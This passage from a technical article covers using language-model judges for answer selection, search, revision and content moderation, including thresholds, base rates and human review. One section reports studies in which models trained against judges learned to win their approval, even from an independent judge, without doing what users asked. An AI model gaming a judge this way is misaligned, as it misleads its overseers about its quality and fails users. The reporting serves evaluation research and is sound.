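| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement came from selecting at all. Tuning the weights added 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. With the program's tuned weights, returning the top-scored answer was better in every row than soft selection, so soft selection seems to matter less when the score is good.

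Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In the researchers' simplified model, if the errors of equally good judges have a correlation of 0.5, using any number of them helps no more than using two independent ones.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. When the judge was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the tuned weight became negative, and the judge's preferences helped rule out wrong options. A version restricted to positive weights, which is essentially HedgeTune, could only ignore such a judge. A real judge is unlikely to be so consistently wrong, and a negative weight fitted on one kind of question could make answers much worse on another.

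### Measured gains from selection, search and revision

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of verdict-first and critique-first judges also included a realistic test of run-time use, in which quality did not fall even with dozens of candidates. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B chose among 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen answer from 0 to 100.

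Selecting by the judge's score beat using a single answer in all 32 combinations. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. The winner's-curse formula predicts a factor of 2.1 if the judges' errors are purely random, so the errors look random, with no sign that the worst ones were concentrated among the top-scored answers.

That is encouraging, but no person graded the answers. The judge and the grader also used the same rubric, written for each question, so both would have given a high score to an answer that satisfied the rubric without being useful. GPT-OSS-20B and the grader come from the same model family and may share other errors. In ordinary use there is usually no rubric for each question, so the judge would have less information to score with. The experiment shows that a judge with a good rubric can find answers that meet it among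 up to 40 candidates, and possibly more.

In the beam-search test, the judge scored partial answers. At each step the answering model wrote N continuations, each up to the next line break, and the system kept the B that the judge thought most likely to become good complete answers. After at most 30 steps, the judge chose among the finished answers. The grader's average scores were:

| Answering model and subject | Judge | Single answer | N = 4, B = 1 | N = 8, B = 2 | N = 20, B = 5 |
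|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
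| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

On science questions, Llama did worse with beam search than with no judge, at every budget. This is more likely because partial answers are hard to judge than because the search selects too strongly. With B at 1, a single bad choice is final, while keeping several partial answers leaves room to recover. Selection at every line does add up quickly, and picking the best of four continuations ten times in a row can produce a divergence of about 6.4, twice that of best-of-64. But the larger searches select at least as strongly at each step and did better, so too much selection is probably not the main cause.

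For revision, the judge used the rubric to pick one to three faults in the answer from a fixed list of eight, such as unsupported claims or an unfinished answer. In a separate step, it wrote concrete feedback without seeing the rubric, so that it couldn't pass on the grading criteria. The answering model then revised its answer once. The average score rose in all eight combinations, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave more useful feedback than GPT-OSS-20B every time.

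The system in this test always delivered the revised answer. Keeping a revision only if the judge scores it higher than the original would bring back the winner's curse. Suppose a revision makes an answer 5 points worse and the judge's measurement of the change has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge will wrongly score the revision higher about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases the judge overestimates the change by an average of 7.6 points.

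### Training against a judge

Reinforcement learning against a judge can go wrong in ways that selection can't. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which small judges learned to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then supplied the rewards for training other language models. Models trained against judges that didn't reason got near-perfect scores from those judges but poor scores from GPT-OSS-120B, and using a bigger judge only delayed this.

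Models trained against reasoning judges also earned steadily higher scores from the larger judge, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to win approval without doing what users asked. A judge that had played no part in the training also scored them highly. One of the models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 90% on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of several much stronger models. Agreement from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that a trained model has improved.

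Best-of-n is much less able than reinforcement learning to bring out rare answers, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely. If the base model writes an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million. Over hundreds of training steps, reinforcement learning can make the same answer the model's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues found failures after such training, so their results don't imply that choosing among a few ordinary drafts would produce the same failures.

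The distinction weakens if the answering model has been trained against a judge. Its ordinary drafts may already contain whatever that judge overrates, so picking the better-scored of even two candidates may select for it. A threshold measured before that training no longer applies, so the developer needs new human ratings of the trained model's answers.

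## Using a reasoning judge for moderation

An error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change a best-of-n ranking, but it can block thousands of harmless posts in moderation, where each item needs its own yes or no. Violations are also rare on most platforms, and missed violations and wrongful blocks differ in how much harm they do. Someone may get hurt if the judge misses a threat, while a wrongly blocked user is annoyed but can usually appeal.

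### Written policies and raters' own sense of harm

A reasoning judge can apply a written policy, but human raters often label content by whether it seems harmful to them. Suppose a policy bans slurs but allows people to quote one in order to condemn it. A user quotes a slur they were called to condemn it, the judge approves the post, and two of three raters mark it as harmful. Those two raters may have overlooked the exception, or they may know about it and disagree with it.

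To find out, the developer shows several raters the policy and asks them whether it prohibits each disputed item and, separately, whether it should. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) also separates whether a model applies a criterion from whether anyone should apply it.

| Raters' answers | Likely cause | Action |
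|---|---|---|
| Most think the judge got the policy wrong | The judge misread the policy | Count a judge error |
| Most agree with the judge about the policy but want a different outcome | The raters reject the policy | Keep the verdict and report the votes to whoever writes the policy |
| They disagree about what the policy prohibits | The policy is unclear | Rewrite the rule and ask again |

Raters disagree fairly often even when they use the same written criterion. Zhang and colleagues had five people apply three narrow criteria to 200 texts. Any two of them agreed 70% of the time on offensive wording, 71% on harmful intent and 83% on usable instructions for causing harm. The researchers deliberately included many texts on which the criteria conflict, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

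Judges also apply their own standards of harm. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under the social network's policy. Models given only short definitions of the banned categories flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged.

A judge may also ignore which criterion it has been given. A message asking how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B called it a violation under both the intent and the instructions criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on chatbot conversations where these two criteria required different labels. The models got both labels right in only 6–17% of cases, whereas random guessing would get 25%. The reference labels came from a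 formula applied to another model's ratings, but they matched the human majority on 84% of the 200 texts for intent and 98% for instructions.

A developer can edit the policy to test whether a judge misreads it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict 64% of the time without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised in custom policies, gave it 36% of the time. If a judge still blocks an item after the rule is deleted, it is probably applying a standard of harm that isn't in the policy. The test should include only items that the judge blocked under the original policy, because otherwise a judge that passes everything would get a perfect score. A developer can also reorder the rules, which doesn't change what the policy means. Reordering lowered DynaGuard's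 accuracy by 7.4 points.

Asking the judge to cite the rule it applied can also show what a disagreement is about. When two models disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude, Majumdar and colleagues found that one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. A person can then decide whether the exception applies. But the citation doesn't prove that the rule determined the verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the gpt-oss-safeguard models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given.

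### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a missed violation costs four times as much as a wrongful block, and p is the calibrated probability that an item violates the policy. Taking the cost of a wrongful block as 1, passing the item has an expected cost of 4p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when:

4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2

The threshold is the loss from a wrongful block divided by the sum of the losses from a wrongful block and a missed violation. Suppose these losses are 1 and 4. An item with a 0.3 probability of being a violation is probably harmless, but passing it has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.7 for blocking it. The developer can set a different threshold for each kind of violation. If missing a spam post is as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the threshold for spam is 0.5.

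The probabilities must be calibrated for the mix of items that the platform receives. Developers often fit the correction on a sample in which about half the items are violations, because a random sample would contain very few. The resulting probabilities are far too high for ordinary traffic, but the developer can adjust them using odds, p / (1 − p):

real odds = sample odds × (odds of a violation in real traffic / odds of a violation in the sample)

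A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. If half the sample but only 1% of real traffic violates the policy, the real odds are 4 × (0.01 / 0.99) / 1, or about 0.04, which is also a probability of about 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the item should pass. It would need a probability of about 0.96 on the sample's scale to reach the threshold. This adjustment assumes that both the violations and the harmless items in the sample resemble those in real traffic.

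### Why most flagged items may be harmless

Suppose 1% of 100,000 items are violations. The judge has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of violations, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it passes 98% of harmless items. It flags 950 of the 1,000 violations, but also 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless items. Only 950 of the 2,930 flagged items, or 32%, are violations. This share is the judge's precision, and it depends heavily on how common violations are:

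| Share of items that are violations | Precision at 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

A judge with 32% precision can still be useful. With the four-to-one weighting of harms, blocking all the flagged items causes 1,980 units of harm and prevents 3,800. If only 0.1% of items were violations, blocking would cause about 2,000 units and prevent only 380, so a higher threshold or no judge at all would be better. Accuracy is as misleading here as percent agreement, since in the 1% example the judge is 98.0% accurate and passing everything would be 99% accurate.

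The Bluesky posts show the same effect. In a random sample, 2.7% of posts were violations, and the open model Gemma 4 had a precision of 42% (the share of posts it flagged that were violations). In a sample of posts that Bluesky's own system had already flagged, 83.7% were violations, and Gemma 4's precision was 87%.

Precision was high in the second sample only because it contained so few harmless posts. The published figures imply that Gemma 4 flagged about 74% of them, compared with only about 3% of the harmless posts in the random sample. One moderation system had already misclassified the harmless posts in the second sample, so they probably looked like violations.

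This matters when a fast classifier filters the items sent to the reasoning judge. Suppose the classifier in the 1% example forwards 98% of violations and 10% of harmless items. The judge then receives 980 violations and 9,900 harmless items. If its sensitivity and specificity stay at 95% and 98%, its precision rises to 82%. But if it wrongly flags 20% of these more difficult harmless items, its precision falls back to 32%. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's specificity on the items that the classifier forwards.

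### Recovering the true rate of violations

The share of items that a judge flags is not the share that violate the policy. In the example, the judge flags 2.93% of items, nearly three times the true rate. If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0093 / 0.93, or 1%.

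When violations are rare, a small error in the judge's specificity changes the estimate a lot. If specificity is 98.5%, the same flagged rate implies that 1.5% of items are violations, but if it is 97.5%, only 0.5% are. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless items. A negative estimate means that the judge flagged fewer items than the number of false alarms expected from the assumed specificity, so that specificity is probably too low for current traffic.

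The formula is most useful for following a trend between human checks, as long as the kinds of content stay similar. If the judge wrongly flags a new meme, violations will appear to rise.

### Guard models with and without reasoning

A guard model is a judge that screens prompts or answers for harmful content. Several recent ones write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that this did not improve accuracy. Na trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the text once and outputs labels. Its average F1 on public benchmarks was 82.9, compared with 82.1 for GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning guard trained on the same 127,465 examples. LeanGuard used about a hundredth of the computation.

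Those two models differ in more than reasoning, so Na also trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning. F1 was 81.4 in both cases. With an older model, T5, removing the reasoning raised F1 from 73.0 to 80.0.

Regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Na suggests that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision the model has already made. The 5% result is weaker evidence for this than the comparison on the same base model, because sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict each time.

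The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. When the developer allowed each guard to flag only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violations and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. If 1% of traffic were violations, about 31% of LeanGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 9% of the reasoning guard's.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) found a similar gap with a larger Llama model. At the same strict setting, the model caught 40.0% of violations without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, including when it was wrong. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Once many harmless items score as high as real violations, no threshold can separate the two groups. The two studies used the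 same training data and many of the same tests, so they are not fully independent.

The effect is not universal. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if source documents supported an answer. On questions about COVID, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning and 70.6% with it, again flagging only 1% of good answers. Averaging the two scores raised the catch rate to 79.2%. Asking the model to state its confidence worked badly at strict thresholds, and without reasoning this method caught no violations on five of nine safety datasets.

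### When the policy changes

LeanGuard learned a single definition of harm from its training labels. If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel examples and train it again. LeanGuard almost matched the reasoning guard with a quarter of the training data, but that is still about 32,000 examples. Putting a new policy in the prompt may not work for a specialised guard. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

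Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy combines several rules or requires several steps. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or changing harms, subtle cases, and risks with too few labelled examples to train a classifier. When OpenAI launches a product, it uses a similar internal judge with strict policies, then adjusts the policies as it learns more. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation.

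In OpenAI's main test, the judge received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, if there were five policies and the errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would produce a score of about 47%. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

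*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning with policies the judge had not seen in training. It classed a pair of item and policy as "hard" when other models tended to disagree about the verdict. Reasoning made little difference on easy pairs but raised a small Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points on hard ones.

Their judge, AdaGuard, can also decide when to reason. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the judge used it and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. On the unseen policies, overall F1 was 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 whether the judge always reasoned or chose when to. Across all the tests, the average response took 2.6 seconds without reasoning, 11.6 when the judge always reasoned and 7.5 when it chose. Language models wrote the test policies and labels, so real policies might give different results.

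More reasoning can also make a judge worse. In the same tests, raising gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its average F1 from 90.5 to 82.0 and increased its response time from 8 to 63 seconds. On Netflix's sensitivity guidelines, a strong general model did slightly better without reasoning.

*LPG* describes a judge that does most of its reasoning in ten internal vectors instead of words, then outputs a verdict and the numbers of the broken rules. The judge ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning and was more accurate on average. A reviewer can see which rules it cited but can't read the reasoning that led to the verdict.

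A small classifier is the better starting point for a stable policy with plenty of labels. A reasoning judge makes more sense for a new policy or one that each customer writes. If the policy later stabilizes, the human labels collected in the meantime can be used to train a classifier.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The same cost calculation shows which items are worth sending to a person. Suppose a review costs 0.4 times as much as a wrongful block, and reviewers miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 5% of harmless items. The expected cost of a review is:

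0.4 + 4 × 0.1p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.35p

| Probability of a violation | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Review has the lowest expected loss for items with scores between about 0.12 and 0.41. The system passes items below that band and blocks those above it. If the band contains more items than the reviewers can handle, the developer raises the assumed loss from each review, which narrows the band toward 0.2. With perfect reviewers, the band would run from 0.10 to 0.60.

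A judge whose reasoning pushes every score towards 0 or 1 will leave this band almost empty. The developer should therefore use a score produced without reasoning, or average over many runs. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach on students' short answers. The judge graded each answer ten times, and the system withheld the grade if too few runs agreed. Requiring more runs to agree lowered the share of answers graded automatically from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised accuracy on those answers from 77.4% to 81.1%.

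These figures imply that the judge was right on only about 52% of the additional answers it withheld, so human review of those answers could help a lot. But almost a fifth of the remaining grades were wrong, even though the runs agreed.

Some items need a person to review them because information is missing, whatever score the judge gives. A policy might allow a picture of an injury in medical education but not as entertainment, and the picture alone may not show its purpose. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could recognise such cases among 2,166 image-text combinations. The best scored only 64.5 out of 100 on macro-F1. It is safer to list the rules that depend on purpose or audience and send items under those rules to a person whenever the system lacks that information.

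*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the relevant policy clauses and the judge's reasons. This saves time, but persuasive reasons can lead a reviewer to repeat the judge's mistake. For perhaps one item in ten, the reviewer should decide before seeing the judge's verdict or reasons. If reviewers disagree with the judge much more often on those items, the reasons are probably influencing them on the rest.

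*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs appeals, deliberation and people who can interpret a community's values. Appeals help identify wrongful blocks, but they reveal few missed violations, because users have no reason to appeal when the system allows their posts.

### Checking the items that passed

If people review only flagged and uncertain items, they will never see the violations that the judge confidently passes. Lu and colleagues faced a similar problem when building their dataset. Two models each labelled every case twice, and experts reviewed every disagreement. The experts also checked 300 randomly chosen unanimous cases in case the models shared a mistake.

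A purely random sample finds few violations when they are rare. In the earlier example, without a review band, the judge passes 97,070 items, including 50 violations. Checking 2,250 of the passed items at random would find about one violation.

Sampling more heavily near the threshold works better. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed violations are among the 500 passed items with the highest scores. The developer checks 250 of those 500, plus 2,000 of the other 96,570. Those 250 should contain about 20 violations. Since the developer checked half the group, each violation found counts as two, so the estimate for the group is about 40.

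The second group will probably contain none, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 145 items. Only a larger random sample can narrow that range, so reviewers should always check some items that the judge passed. They should see passed and flagged items mixed together, without knowing which are which.

Searching for content similar to known violations can find others that moderation missed. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unlabeled posts that most resembled ones Bluesky had moderated, and judged 34.6% of them to be violations, about 13 times the rate in the random sample. This percentage doesn't estimate the violation rate among passed posts in general, because the search selected likely violations. To include such posts in an estimate of the missed total, the developer counts all the close matches, checks a random sample of them, and removes all the matches from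 the other groups so that no item counts twice.
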